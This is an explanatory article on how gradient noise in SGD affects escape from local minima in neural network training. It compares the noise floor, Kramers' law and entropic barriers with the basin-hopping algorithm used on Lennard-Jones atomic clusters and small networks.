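# Basin hopping and escape from local minima: when noise helps training and when it hurts

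## Basins, barriers and the noise in gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. At each step, gradient descent computes the slope of the loss at the current weights (the gradient) and moves the weights slightly downhill. A procedure that only goes downhill stops in the first valley it reaches, even if a lower one lies beyond the next hill.

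Engineers rarely compute the exact slope, because that would mean running the network on every example before every step. They estimate it from a small random sample, so each step contains a random error, which sometimes pushes the weights uphill. Can this randomness move training into a better valley, and what are its drawbacks?

### Two valleys on one curve

Suppose the network has a single weight, w. As w increases, the loss drops steeply to 0.5 at w = 2, climbs to 1.0 at w = 3, falls slowly to 0.3 at w = 7, and then rises slowly without limit. The loss curve has a narrow valley on the left and a wide, slightly lower one on the right.

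The points w = 2 and w = 7 are local minima because every small move away from either one raises the loss. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which gradient descent without noise ends at that minimum (or in the same connected region of low loss). Here the two basins meet at w = 3. A barrier is the smallest rise in loss needed to pass from one basin to another along a continuous path. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, compute it as the lowest loss on the edge of the basin minus the loss at its minimum. That gives a barrier of 0.5 for leaving the narrow valley and 0.7 for leaving the wide one.

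A valley has a depth, a width and a curvature, and arguments about noise often confuse them. Depth is the height of the barrier above the bottom. Width is the distance from the bottom to the edge, which is 1 for the narrow valley and 4 for the wide one. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes at the bottom. If a valley were an exact parabola up to its edge, its depth would equal half the curvature times the width squared, so any two would determine the third. The curvatures would then be 1 for the narrow valley and about 0.09 for the wide one. But real valleys need not be parabolas. Carving a notch 0.01 across and 0.001 deep into the floor at w = 7 raises the curvature at the new minimum to about 80 but hardly changes the valley's depth or width.

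"Flat" minima have low curvature and "sharp" minima have high curvature. With many weights, curvature differs by direction, and researchers measure it by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A known defect of this measure is that it depends on how the weights are scaled. In many common networks, one can multiply one layer's weights by a constant and divide another's by the same constant without changing the output. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that one can change the curvature at will this way. For example, a model with two weights x and y, output xy and target 1 has the loss ½(xy − 1)². At x = y = 1, the largest eigenvalue is 2. At x = 10 and y = 0.1, the output is the same but the largest eigenvalue is about 100. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses a product of two weights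 to argue that this problem affects the volume of a basin less than it affects curvature.

Barriers are also harder to define in many dimensions. On a curve there is only one way from one valley to the other, but in a space of millions of weights a path can go around the hill. Huang and Deng review experiments in which the straight line between two separately trained networks crosses high loss while a curved path between them stays near zero. High loss on the straight line therefore does not prove that a barrier separates the two networks. Training may not take a low-loss path even when one exists. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) starts from the observation that such paths often join basins and that training still stays in one of them.

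Descent can also stall at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as at a mountain pass. Early theoretical work, by analogy with disordered magnets, suggested that in high dimensions saddles are very common and poor local minima are exponentially rare. Huang and Deng caution that nobody has verified the assumptions behind this work for practical networks.

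Noise can move gradient descent off an ordinary saddle more easily than over a barrier, because a small random displacement in a downhill direction grows exponentially by itself. Furman and colleagues contrast this with degenerate saddles, where the loss falls only as a higher power of the displacement. With all constants set to 1 and a starting displacement of 0.001, their equations give an escape time of about 7 units for an ordinary saddle and about 125,000 for one where the loss falls as the fourth power, although neither has a barrier.

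### Where the noise comes from

Write L(w) for the loss averaged over all n training examples. Full-batch gradient descent uses the exact slope ∇L(w). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of B examples at each step and uses the average slope on those, g(w):

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·g(wₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, define gradient noise as the difference between the batch slope and the full slope, ξ = g(w) − ∇L(w). Substituting this into the update gives

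wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) − ηξₜ

which is ordinary descent plus a random push with mean zero. No approximation has entered so far.

The size of the push depends on the batch size. If the slope on one example has variance σ² around the full slope, the sum of B independent slopes has variance Bσ², so their average has variance Bσ²/B² = σ²/B. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove the version for many weights and add a correction factor of 1 − B/n for batches drawn without replacement from a fixed dataset of n examples. For 128 examples out of 50,000, the factor is 0.997 and has little effect. When the batch is the whole dataset, the factor and the noise are both zero. The proof assumes that the noise has finite variance, which contradicts the heavy-tail hypothesis, but the noise doesn't have to be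 Gaussian (bell-shaped).

A larger batch size B weakens the noise equally in all directions. The effect of the noise also depends on the learning rate η. Each step adds η²σ²/B to the variance of the weights, and descent needs on the order of 1/η steps to cover a given distance, so the variance accumulated over that distance is proportional to ησ²/B. This is why the ratio η/B, called the noise scale, appears throughout the subject. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman call it the effective temperature, by analogy with the random motion of heated particles.

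### The noise floor in a single valley

The price of noise shows up in the simplest possible valley, a parabola with loss ½ax², where a is the curvature and the minimum lies at x = 0. The slope is ax. With gradient noise of variance σ²/B, the SGD update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)xₜ − ηξₜ

The new noise is independent of the current position, so variances add. If V is the variance of x, one step turns it into

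Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)²Vₜ + η²σ²/B

For ηa between 0 and 2, the first factor is below 1 and the variance settles where one step no longer changes it. Setting Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ and solving gives

V = ησ² / (B·a·(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ² / (2Ba)

where the approximation holds for small ηa. The mean of x shrinks to zero, so the average excess loss is ½aV, or

ησ² / (2B(2 − ηa)) ≈ ησ² / (4B)

This is the noise floor. SGD with a fixed learning rate gets close to the minimum and then fluctuates around it for as long as training continues. Curvature does not appear in the approximate formula because in a flatter valley the weight moves further from the minimum, but the loss rises less with distance, and the two effects cancel.

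The table uses a = 1, σ² = 1 and a starting point of x = 2, where the loss is 2. The fifth column gives the number of steps until the remaining part of that initial loss has shrunk to the level of the floor.

| Learning rate η | Batch size B | Variance of x | Excess loss | Steps | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 50 | 50 |
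| 0.1 | 2 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 24 | 48 |

Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size about halves the floor, and both require about the same number of examples. The larger batch needs fewer steps, which helps on parallel hardware. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) proves a more general result for linear regression, that for a fixed number of examples, increasing the batch size up to a critical value does not worsen statistical performance.

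Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, studied the same model with many directions of different curvature and found that it reproduced much of how real networks respond to batch size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) builds on that model. The floor does not require an exactly parabolic loss. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (Pohjankukka and Heikkonen, 2026) cites a theorem of Gower and colleagues that covers a broader class of single-valley losses. It gives a bound on the squared distance from the minimum that falls towards 2ησ²/μ, where μ is a lower limit on the curvature and σ² is now the variance of the batch slope. For the first row of the table, this limit is 0.2, about four times the true value.

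### Exploration against convergence

Noise can only raise the loss when there is one valley, but when there are two it can also move the weight to a better one. In the earlier example, the curve has minima at w = 2 and w = 7, and each valley can be approximated as a parabola. At η = 0.1 and B = 1, the weight in the narrow valley has a standard deviation of about 0.23 around the bottom. The edge is 1 away, so the weight rarely escapes. At η = 1, the standard deviation is about equal to the distance to the edge, and the weight soon escapes. But at that learning rate, noise adds about 0.26 to the average loss in the wide valley, bringing it to 0.56, which is higher than the loss at the bottom of the narrow valley. The move therefore helps only if the noise then falls, which is one reason to lower the learning rate late in training.

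Small batches "lose gradient precision but gain exploratory noise", according to *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). Furman and colleagues accept that noise can free training from a bad basin but call it a "costly and indirect" way out, because strong noise also moves the weights to higher loss and obscures the gradient.

The word "noise" covers several practices, which affect this floor differently. Sampling noise comes with the batches, and its strength and direction depend on the data and the current weights. Injected noise is a random push that the engineer adds, usually equally strong in all directions. A formula in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (Balsubramani, 2026) implies that if the size of the push stays fixed, a smaller learning rate raises the floor. A push of standard deviation 0.1 at every step gives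 the same floor of 0.026 at η = 0.1, but halving η raises it to 0.051 because descent corrects each push more slowly. With a random restart, the engineer moves the weights to a new starting point, runs descent without noise, and keeps the better result. This leaves no floor because the randomness stops before the descent begins. Basin-hopping, a method from chemistry, also separates the random move from the descent.

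Deciding when to make such a move is hard. Balsubramani tested a scheme that descends until progress stalls, then makes a large escape move. On an artificial surface with a shallow and a deep basin, it found the deep minimum in all 16 runs, in a median of 553 steps, while ordinary SGD never did. But the scheme then started to escape the deep minimum too, because progress also stalls there. On an image-recognition network, random kicks with a similar trigger lowered the best accuracy on held-out images in all three runs. Three runs are few, but the results on the artificial surface clearly did not predict those on the network.

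"Better" can also mean either a lower training loss or better results on data the network has not seen. Arguments that noise finds lower valleys concern training loss, while arguments that it finds flatter ones usually concern results on unseen data. When training reuses the same examples many times, one can improve without the other. When Balsubramani compared optimizers (rules for turning slopes into steps) on image classifiers, Lion reached the lowest training loss but had the widest gap between training and test loss, 0.52 to 0.58 against 0.18 to 0.32 for the others. Its share of wrong answers on the test images was still no higher than that of Adam, another common optimizer, so claims about results on unseen data need to specify the measure.

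### Four views of noise in training

One view is that noise acts like temperature and occasionally lifts the weights over a barrier, so how long they stay in a basin depends on its depth. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports escape times that fit such a law, with temperature proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Şimşekli and colleagues propose instead that gradient noise contains occasional very large values that throw the weights clear of a basin in one jump, so escape time depends on the basin's width and not its depth. A third view is that noise biases training towards regions of low curvature. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that stronger noise makes a flat final minimum more likely by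 prolonging the early, exploratory phase. A fourth view is that noise mostly slows training down along a route it would have taken anyway. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which networks that switched from high to low noise reached the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout.

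## Basin-hopping: perturb, descend, then accept or reject

Basin-hopping is a method for finding the lowest point of a function with many valleys. It is a useful comparison for SGD because it alternates a random jump with a complete, noiseless descent, while SGD mixes noise and descent in every step.

In 1987 Li and Scheraga searched for the lowest-energy shape of Met-enkephalin, a chain of five amino acids, as a small case of protein folding. They alternated random changes of shape with full energy minimizations. *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters* (Wales and Doye, 1997) applied essentially the same algorithm to clusters of atoms and named it basin-hopping. Computer scientists use the same loop on discrete problems, such as planning delivery routes, and call it iterated local search.

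### One round of the algorithm

The search starts at a local minimum x with energy E(x). In network training the loss would take the place of the energy. Each round has three parts:

1. Perturb: add a random displacement to every coordinate. Wales and Doye drew each one uniformly between −s and s, where s is the step size.
2. Descend: minimize the energy from the displaced point, without noise, until the search reaches a local minimum y.
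3. Accept or reject: if E(y) is no higher than E(x), move to y. If it is higher, move to y with probability exp(−(E(y) − E(x))/T), and otherwise return to x.

The program also saves the lowest minimum it has seen so far, so a later move uphill loses nothing.

The third part is the Metropolis test, which physicists use to simulate matter at a fixed temperature T. At T = 0.8, the value Wales and Doye used, the test accepts a rise of 1 with probability exp(−1.25), or about 0.29, and a rise of 5 with probability 0.002. At T = 0.1 it accepts a rise of 1 only about once in 22,000 tries. At zero temperature it accepts no rise, and at infinite temperature it accepts every move. The test compares only the two minima, so the height of the hill between them doesn't affect the result.

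### A staircase in place of hills

Wales and Doye describe the method as a search on a transformed surface, on which each point takes the energy of the minimum that descent reaches from it:

Ẽ(x) = min{E(x)}

where "min" stands for a local minimization started at x. The result looks like a staircase, with one flat step for each basin. For the example curve from the previous section, with minima at w = 2 and w = 7, the transformed version equals 0.5 everywhere to the left of the hilltop at w = 3 and 0.3 everywhere to the right. The hill is gone, and both minima have kept their energies. Older methods that smoothed the surface could not promise this, since the lowest point of a smoothed surface may lead back to the wrong minimum of the original.

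With a step size of 2, a jump from w = 2 lands between 0 and 4. One jump in four lands beyond the hilltop. Descent then takes w to 7, and the test accepts the new minimum because it is lower. SGD at η = 0.1 and B = 1 rarely reached the edge of the same valley.

The width of a basin still matters. A jump of at most 2 from w = 7 lands between 5 and 9, so the search cannot return to the narrow valley at any temperature. Doye, Wales and Miller, in *Thermodynamics and the Global Optimization of Lennard-Jones clusters* (1998), point out that such one-way connections break the symmetry that a Metropolis simulation needs for exact temperature statistics, though the error was small in their tests.

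In many dimensions, jumps also help because they can cross the boundary between two basins anywhere. Ordinary thermal motion crosses mainly through the lowest passes, which it must first reach.

### Clusters of up to 110 atoms

A Lennard-Jones cluster is a simple model of a droplet of a noble gas such as argon. Two atoms at distance r have the energy 4(1/r¹² − 1/r⁶), in units that make the lowest possible value −1. They repel each other when close and attract when further apart, and the energy of the cluster is the sum over all pairs. Wales and Doye quote an extrapolation of about 10⁶⁰ energy minima for 147 atoms, and add that a different fitting formula gives 10²⁵⁹.

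They made seven runs for each cluster size up to 110 atoms. Five runs started from random positions and took 5,000 steps each. The other two took 200 steps each, one starting from the best structure with one more atom and the other from the best structure with one fewer. The program tuned the step size until the test accepted half of the moves. Together, the runs found all the lowest-energy structures then known and three new ones, at 69, 78 and 107 atoms.

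The success rates varied widely, as a selection from the results of Wales and Doye shows:

| Atoms | Type of structure | Successful runs from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Truncated octahedron | 4 of 5 |
| 69 | Icosahedral (new) | 3 of 5 |
| 75 | Decahedral | 4 of 100 |
| 78 | Icosahedral (new) | 0 of 5 |
| 102 | Decahedral | 3 of 100 |
| 107 | Icosahedral (new) | 1 of 5 |
| 192 | Decahedral | 0 of 50, with 10,000 steps each |

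At 76, 77, 78, 103 and 104 atoms, only the short runs that started from a neighboring size's structure found the best structure. The complete list therefore depends partly on these runs, although the program had found the neighboring structures by itself. Wales and Doye also note that researchers had first found 93% of the lowest structures in this range through physical insight rather than general search.

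### Why annealing gets stuck at 38 atoms

Most of these clusters pack best as icosahedra, with layers of atoms around a center, but the best 38-atom structure is a truncated octahedron, a piece of ordinary crystal. Its energy is only 0.676 below that of the best icosahedral structure, and the two structures lie far apart. Each sits at the bottom of a funnel, a set of downhill routes through many minima to the same low one. One survey, *Structural relaxation in atomic clusters*, counted 28 minima in the crystal funnel and 446 in the icosahedral one.

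Simulated annealing is the classic method for such problems. It makes small random moves on the original energy surface, without minimizing between them, and applies the Metropolis test to each move while slowly lowering the temperature. A 38-atom cluster solidifies at a temperature of about 0.17, where icosahedral structures are far more probable than the crystal because there are so many of them. They also resemble the liquid more closely, which makes their funnel easier to enter, according to *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*. The crystal becomes more probable only below about 0.11, when the cluster has too little thermal energy to climb out of the icosahedral funnel, so annealing leaves it in an icosahedral structure instead of the crystal.

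At 75 atoms the changeover comes even later, at about 0.09, and there are many more minima. Wales and Doye considered 38 atoms the first difficult test for any general search method and 75 the second. They believed no unbiased method before theirs had passed the second.

Basin-hopping only partly removes this obstacle. A path from one funnel to the other still passes through high-energy minima, which the acceptance test rejects at low temperature. Doye and colleagues attribute the method's success to a change in the odds of visiting these intermediate minima.

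On the original surface, and treating each valley as a parabola, the probability of finding the cluster in a given minimum is proportional to

exp(−E/T) / ν³ᴺ⁻⁶

where N is the number of atoms and ν is the average frequency at which the cluster vibrates there. A low frequency means low curvature, so heat favors flat minima. On the staircase the curvature drops out, and the probability is proportional to

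A·exp(−E/T)

where A is the size of the basin. Both formulas also contain the same factor for symmetry.

The effect is large because 38 atoms give an exponent of 108. Doye and Wales report in *On the Thermodynamics of Global Optimization* that the liquid-like minima have a frequency 0.864 times that of the truncated octahedron, the best structure. Raised to the power 108, this difference multiplies the weight of each liquid-like minimum by about 7 million. On the staircase, the weight depends on basin size instead, and a liquid-like basin is only 0.00122 times as large, which divides its weight by about 800. The liquid-like minima therefore no longer dominate as soon as the temperature rises, so the search visits both the truncated octahedron and the minima that connect the funnels over a broad range of temperatures.

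The simulations fit this account. At T = 0.4 the 38-atom search stayed in one funnel for many steps, and at T = 0.9 it crossed between funnels more often. Raising the temperature further hardly slowed the search for the best structure, even though the test then accepts almost every move. At infinite temperature the search would still spend 0.24% of its steps at the truncated octahedron. So for this cluster, success depended mainly on descent and little on rejection, provided that the program saved the best result. The 55-atom cluster has a single funnel and an estimated 10²¹ minima, yet above T = 1.5 the search needed fewer than 200 minimizations on average.

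*Physical perspectives on the global optimization of atomic clusters* compares annealing with basin-hopping on a 38-atom cluster. Only 2% of long annealing runs entered the correct funnel (the text has "icosahedral" here, evidently a slip), compared with 13% of basin-hopping runs that accepted only downhill moves. These percentages don't account for computing time, and every basin-hopping step includes a full minimization.

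### A lower structure at 98 atoms

None of these results proves that a structure is the lowest possible. Wales and Doye list an energy of −543.642957 for 98 atoms, which an earlier genetic algorithm had also reached. Leary and Doye's 1999 paper, *New Tetrahedral Global Minimum for the 98-atom Lennard-Jones Cluster*, reported a new type of structure with an energy 0.022 lower.

The search that found the new structure used a variant of basin-hopping that accepts only downhill moves and restarts from a random point when progress stalls. It reached that structure from 6 of 1,000 starts and was fifteen times more likely to end at the best icosahedral one. The original algorithm later found the new structure too, so earlier searches had missed it because they used too few runs. The online catalog of these clusters, *Lennard-Jones Clusters* (Doye, 1997), includes a request for readers to send in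 any improvement.

### When the minima themselves form a trap

The hills between minima don't affect basin-hopping, so its success depends on how the minima are arranged. Herman, Ozgul and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms for Quantum Advantage in Global Optimization of Nonconvex Functions*, tested it on functions that are sums over coordinates. One of these functions has two valleys in each coordinate, which gives it about 10⁶⁰ minima in 200 dimensions. Basin-hopping solved it in about five minutes because every minimum except the best has a lower neighbor. This required a temperature of one divided by the number of dimensions; the search was much less effective at a temperature of 1.

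The Rastrigin function, a common test problem, is a bowl covered with ripples. Its minima lie near the whole numbers and get lower towards zero, so a search that moves from each minimum to a lower neighbor reaches the lowest. Herman and colleagues changed the bowl so that this no longer works. From their formula, the minima near 0, 1 and 2 in each coordinate are about 0, 36 and 6.5 above the lowest. A search at 2 has to accept a rise of about 30 to reach 1, and at T = 1 the probability of accepting it is about one in ten trillion.

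A jump of more than about 1.5 could clear the bad minimum in one coordinate. But the same jump also moves all the other coordinates, and the chance that they all land in the right place shrinks with each added dimension. That would explain why the measured running time grew exponentially with dimension. Changing the temperature made no major difference. The benchmark used only five runs per dimension, but the cause is clear from the heights of the minima.

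### A version with a convergence proof

*Proximal basin hopping* (Lauga, Molinari and Vaiter, 2026) proves that a modified basin-hopping algorithm finds the global minimum under stated conditions. Each round, the algorithm draws N random points around the current one and descends from all of them. It then averages the positions of the resulting minima, weighting each by exp(−f/δ), where f is the function's value at that minimum and δ acts as a temperature. It descends once more from the average and keeps the result if its value is no higher than before. The temperature falls every round. If a round brings no improvement, a second parameter grows so that the search range shrinks more slowly.

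On the example curve, suppose one sample reaches each valley and δ = 0.1. The minimum at w = 7 then gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the one at w = 2. The weighted average is about 6.4, and descent from there ends at 7.

The theorem guarantees convergence to the global minimum with high probability if N is large enough, even when N stays fixed. Its main assumptions are these:

- The global minimum is a single point, and every other local minimum is higher by at least some fixed gap.
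- Any bounded region contains only finitely many separate minima or connected sets of minima.
- Far from the origin, the function grows at least as fast as one power of the distance and at most as fast as another.
- The local solver takes almost every starting point to a local minimum, and its result varies continuously within each basin.

A further condition ensures that the idealized version of each step has a solution. The value of N needed depends on the path of the search, so the proof cannot give it in advance, and a user cannot rely on the proof to decide when to stop. The assumptions also do not cover every problem on which the method was tried. The global minimum of a Lennard-Jones cluster is never a single point, because rotating the cluster leaves its energy unchanged. The same is usually true of neural networks, because swapping two hidden nodes along with their connections leaves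 the output unchanged.

Lauga and colleagues gave each method the same processor time in their experiments. The new method was competitive with ordinary basin-hopping in up to about 10 dimensions and better above that, on problems of up to 200 dimensions. They also fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. On these, the new method with five samples per round had a lower average error than basin-hopping on 13 of 14 datasets. But they averaged only three runs, and the spread between runs was often as large as the difference between the methods. The test runs also used only 5 or 10 local steps per descent, while the theorem assumes that each descent is complete.

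### What basin-hopping found in small networks

Chemists have used the same tools to map the loss of small neural networks. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, trained networks to predict which of four shapes a three-atom cluster would settle into. They searched for minima with basin-hopping, using the slope of the loss over all the training data. They found 162 minima for a network with three hidden nodes (28 weights) and 19,045 for one with six (52 weights). No other minimum did significantly better on new data than the one with the lowest training loss, so searching for the lowest minimum was worthwhile for this task.

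There was less reason to search in a larger network, which had about 8,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. The landscape had a single funnel, and all the minima that Ballard and colleagues found lay within a narrow range of training loss. At these minima, the network misclassified only 13.3% to 16.2% of test images. The mistakes differed between minima, so choosing another minimum changes which images the network gets wrong much more than how many. By contrast, fitting a curve with only five parameters produced 89 minima, and the best was about ten times lower than the rest, so the number of minima is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

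In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) chose a task small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so there are only four training examples. They found bad minima even here, using networks with one to six hidden nodes, which rules out any general claim that neural networks have none. They also added a penalty on large weights to the loss and found fewer minima when the penalty was stronger. Ballard and colleagues saw the same effect. Whether a network has bad minima therefore depends partly on choices the engineer makes before any noise is introduced.

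These studies used small datasets and networks with at most thousands of weights. They show that the danger of poor minima should be measured rather than assumed, but they don't show that a language model's loss landscape has a single funnel.

### Why the recipe does not carry over to large networks

Computing time is the most obvious obstacle. Wales and Doye used 5,000 minimizations in one long run. If training a network takes a day, training it 5,000 times in a row would take almost 14 years. Descent from a perturbed network may be quicker than training from scratch, but only if the perturbation has left most of what the network learned intact.

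That condition is hard to meet when there are many weights. If each weight moves by a random amount between −s and s, the expected rise in a parabolic loss is s²/6 times the sum of the curvatures. For s = 0.01 and an average curvature of 0.01, the rise is about 0.00002 with a hundred weights and 0.17 with a million. In a large problem, even a small change to each weight can therefore undo much of the training, but a much smaller change may never leave the basin.

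Better-designed jumps can help. Agrawal, Ciarpaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Nonconvex optimization methods for ground states in disordered continuous-spin models*, studied a lattice of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbors and with random local fields. One of their variants averages the random displacements over neighboring sites, so that nearby magnets turn together. Their basin-hopping methods reached lower energies than simulated annealing with the same amount of computation. The averaging relies on knowing which magnets are neighbors, and there is no equally obvious rule for which weights in a large network should move together. Experiments that add noise to such networks have mostly used simpler perturbations.

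The Metropolis test uses the difference between two losses, but a batch gives only an estimate of it. Suppose two networks differ by 0.001 in average loss, and the difference on single examples has a standard deviation of 0.5. It takes a million examples to reduce the standard error to 0.0005, half the true difference. Errors also make the test too lenient. If the estimated difference has a Gaussian error with standard deviation T, the probability of accepting a rise of 5T increases from 0.0067 to about 0.011, as if the temperature were higher.

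### The two parts that SGD lacks

SGD receives a new kick at every step, before it has finished descending from the last one. In a valley of curvature 1 with η = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining displacement, so removing nine tenths takes 22 steps, each with its own kick. A basin-hopping jump can land high on a far slope because the descent that follows will bring it down. SGD has to cross the barrier through a run of kicks while the slope pulls it back, or through one exceptionally large kick. If the kicks are small, the barrier's height matters again, and Kramers' law, a formula for escape by thermal motion, becomes relevant.

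SGD also never rejects a step, even one that carries it from a good basin into a worse one. It doesn't compare the two minima, so any preference for better basins has to come from how easily the noise moves it into and out of them. Balsubramani's scheme had this weakness and began to leave the deep minimum as well as the shallow one. A Metropolis test at low temperature would have returned it to the deep one.

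Engineers roughly approximate both the descent and the accept-or-reject step. They lower the learning rate at the end of training, which allows a nearly complete descent, and they save several versions of the network to compare afterwards. But each of these happens once per run, while basin-hopping does both in every round. SGD with a falling learning rate is closer to simulated annealing, since its noise acts on the original surface and gradually fades. Annealing failed on the 38-atom cluster because the easiest funnel to enter was the wrong one. That cannot happen on a landscape with a single funnel, such as the one Ballard and colleagues found for their digit network.

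## The case that noise acts like heat and lifts training over barriers

A particle in a warm liquid receives constant small pushes from the molecules around it. If it lies in a hollow, most of the pushes cancel out, but occasionally a run of them carries it over the edge. In the thermal view of SGD, gradient noise does the same to a network's weights. This view is attractive mainly because it gives explicit formulas for how escape depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the height of the barrier.

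### The temperature of SGD

Physicists model such a particle with Langevin dynamics. In a short time dt, the weights move downhill by ∇L(w)·dt and receive a Gaussian push with variance 2T·dt in each direction. T is the temperature, in the same units as the loss.

To match this to SGD, let one training step take a time η. The model then adds a variance of 2Tη per step. If gradient noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, SGD adds η²σ²/B. The two agree when

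T = ησ²/(2B)

In the single parabolic valley with curvature a, Langevin dynamics gives the weight a variance of T/a. This matches the small-step result for SGD, ησ²/(2Ba).

Definitions of the temperature differ. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, arrive at the same temperature, but their noise variance already includes the 1/B. Other papers define the temperature as η/B, or as η alone. These definitions are fine for stating proportions, but escape times depend exponentially on T, so doubling T by mistake can turn a factor of 22,000 into 150.

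If the dynamics run long enough, the probability density of the weights settles to

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T)

The example curve has a narrow valley of loss 0.5 and a wide one of loss 0.3. With η = 0.1, B = 1 and σ² = 1, the temperature T is 0.05, and the density is e⁴ ≈ 55 times as high at the bottom of the wide valley as at the bottom of the narrow one. The wide valley's extra room multiplies this by about 3.4, so training would spend about 185 times as long there. At T = 0.5, the ratio of the densities falls to 1.5. Low temperatures therefore strongly favor the lower-loss valley, wherever training starts, but only once the weights have had time to cross between the valleys many times.

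### Kramers' law

The time needed follows from Kramers' law, which Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews along with its proofs. In one dimension, the average time to get from one minimum to the next is

τ ≈ 2π/√(a·|b|) · exp(ΔL/T)

where ΔL is the barrier, a is the curvature at the minimum and b is the (negative) curvature at the top of the barrier. The approximation holds when T is small compared with ΔL.

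For a barrier of 0.1, the exponential factor is about 150 at T = 0.02 and about 22,000 at T = 0.01. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate is enough to halve the temperature, which squares the factor. Halving the learning rate also doubles the number of steps in a given time, because time here is η times the number of steps.

The exponent contains the height of the barrier but not its width. To see why, suppose the weight climbs a slope s at speed v. The noise must both cancel the slope's pull and move the weight, so it must push at a rate of v + s. Gaussian noise keeps this up for a time t with a probability of about exp(−(v + s)²t/(4T)). Each unit of distance takes a time 1/v and so adds (v + s)²/(4Tv) to the size of the exponent. This amount is smallest at v = s, where it equals s/T. Slope times distance is height, so the whole climb adds ΔL/T. A wider barrier of the same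 height has gentler slopes, which offset the extra distance. The argument depends on Gaussian noise, for which one enormous push is far less likely than a run of moderate ones. Şimşekli and colleagues dispute the assumption that the noise is Gaussian.

Berglund describes the escape as a series of independent attempts, each with the same small chance of success, so a run that has waited a long time is no closer to leaving. The waiting time therefore has an exponential distribution. About 10% of runs leave within a tenth of the average time, and about 5% take more than three times the average.

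### Narrow passes in many dimensions

With many weights, the factor in front of the exponential can matter as much as the exponential itself. The formula becomes

τ ≈ (2π/|b₁|) · √(|det H_pass| / det H_min) · exp(ΔL/T)

where b₁ is the negative curvature at the pass, in the direction of the crossing. Each determinant is the product of the curvatures in all directions, at the pass or at the minimum. A broad pass shortens the wait because the weights can get through it from more positions, and a narrow pass lengthens it.

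Small differences in curvature multiply across directions. If 100 directions are each 10% more curved at the pass than at the minimum, the escape time grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117. With 1,000 such directions, the factor is about 5 × 10²⁰. Physicists call this an entropic barrier because it comes from the scarcity of ways through the pass, not from its height. Raising the temperature doesn't reduce the factor, since it doesn't depend on T.

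The Eyring-Kramers formula breaks down when a curvature is zero, and large networks have many directions that are almost flat. Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari (2022), in *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula*, prove an upper bound on the crossing time that also holds when the minima and passes are flat. The bound replaces the curvatures with the distance between the two minima and the size of the smallest surface that separates them.

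Di Carlo and colleagues looked for entropic barriers in image-recognition networks. They trained networks separately, joined them by curved paths of low loss, and found that the curvature of the loss rose towards the middle of each path. They then placed a network on one of these paths and trained it with SGD, moving the weights back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The network drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss increased along the way. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made it drift faster.

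So noise can also confine training. The experiment measured only the force along the path, because unconstrained SGD left the path. The simplified model that accompanies the experiment overstates the effect by a factor of 2, though this does not affect the measurements. For a single direction of curvature g, the entropic height is ½T·ln g, not T·ln g.

### Noise that is stronger in steep directions

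Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. For squared error, the gradient on one example is the network's error on it times the sensitivity of the output to the weights. Where the output is highly sensitive in some direction, the loss curves sharply and the gradients differ widely between examples, so the noise is strongest in the valley's steepest directions.

Xie and colleagues assume that near a minimum the noise covariance (the matrix of its variances and correlations) equals the Hessian divided by B. A direction of curvature h then has its own temperature, ηh/(2B), and the average escape time becomes

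τ = (2π/|H_b|) · exp[(2BΔL/η) · (s/H_a + (1 − s)/|H_b|)]

H_a and H_b are the curvatures along the escape direction at the minimum and at the pass. The number s, between 0 and 1, depends on the path and sets how much of the climb happens at each of the two temperatures.

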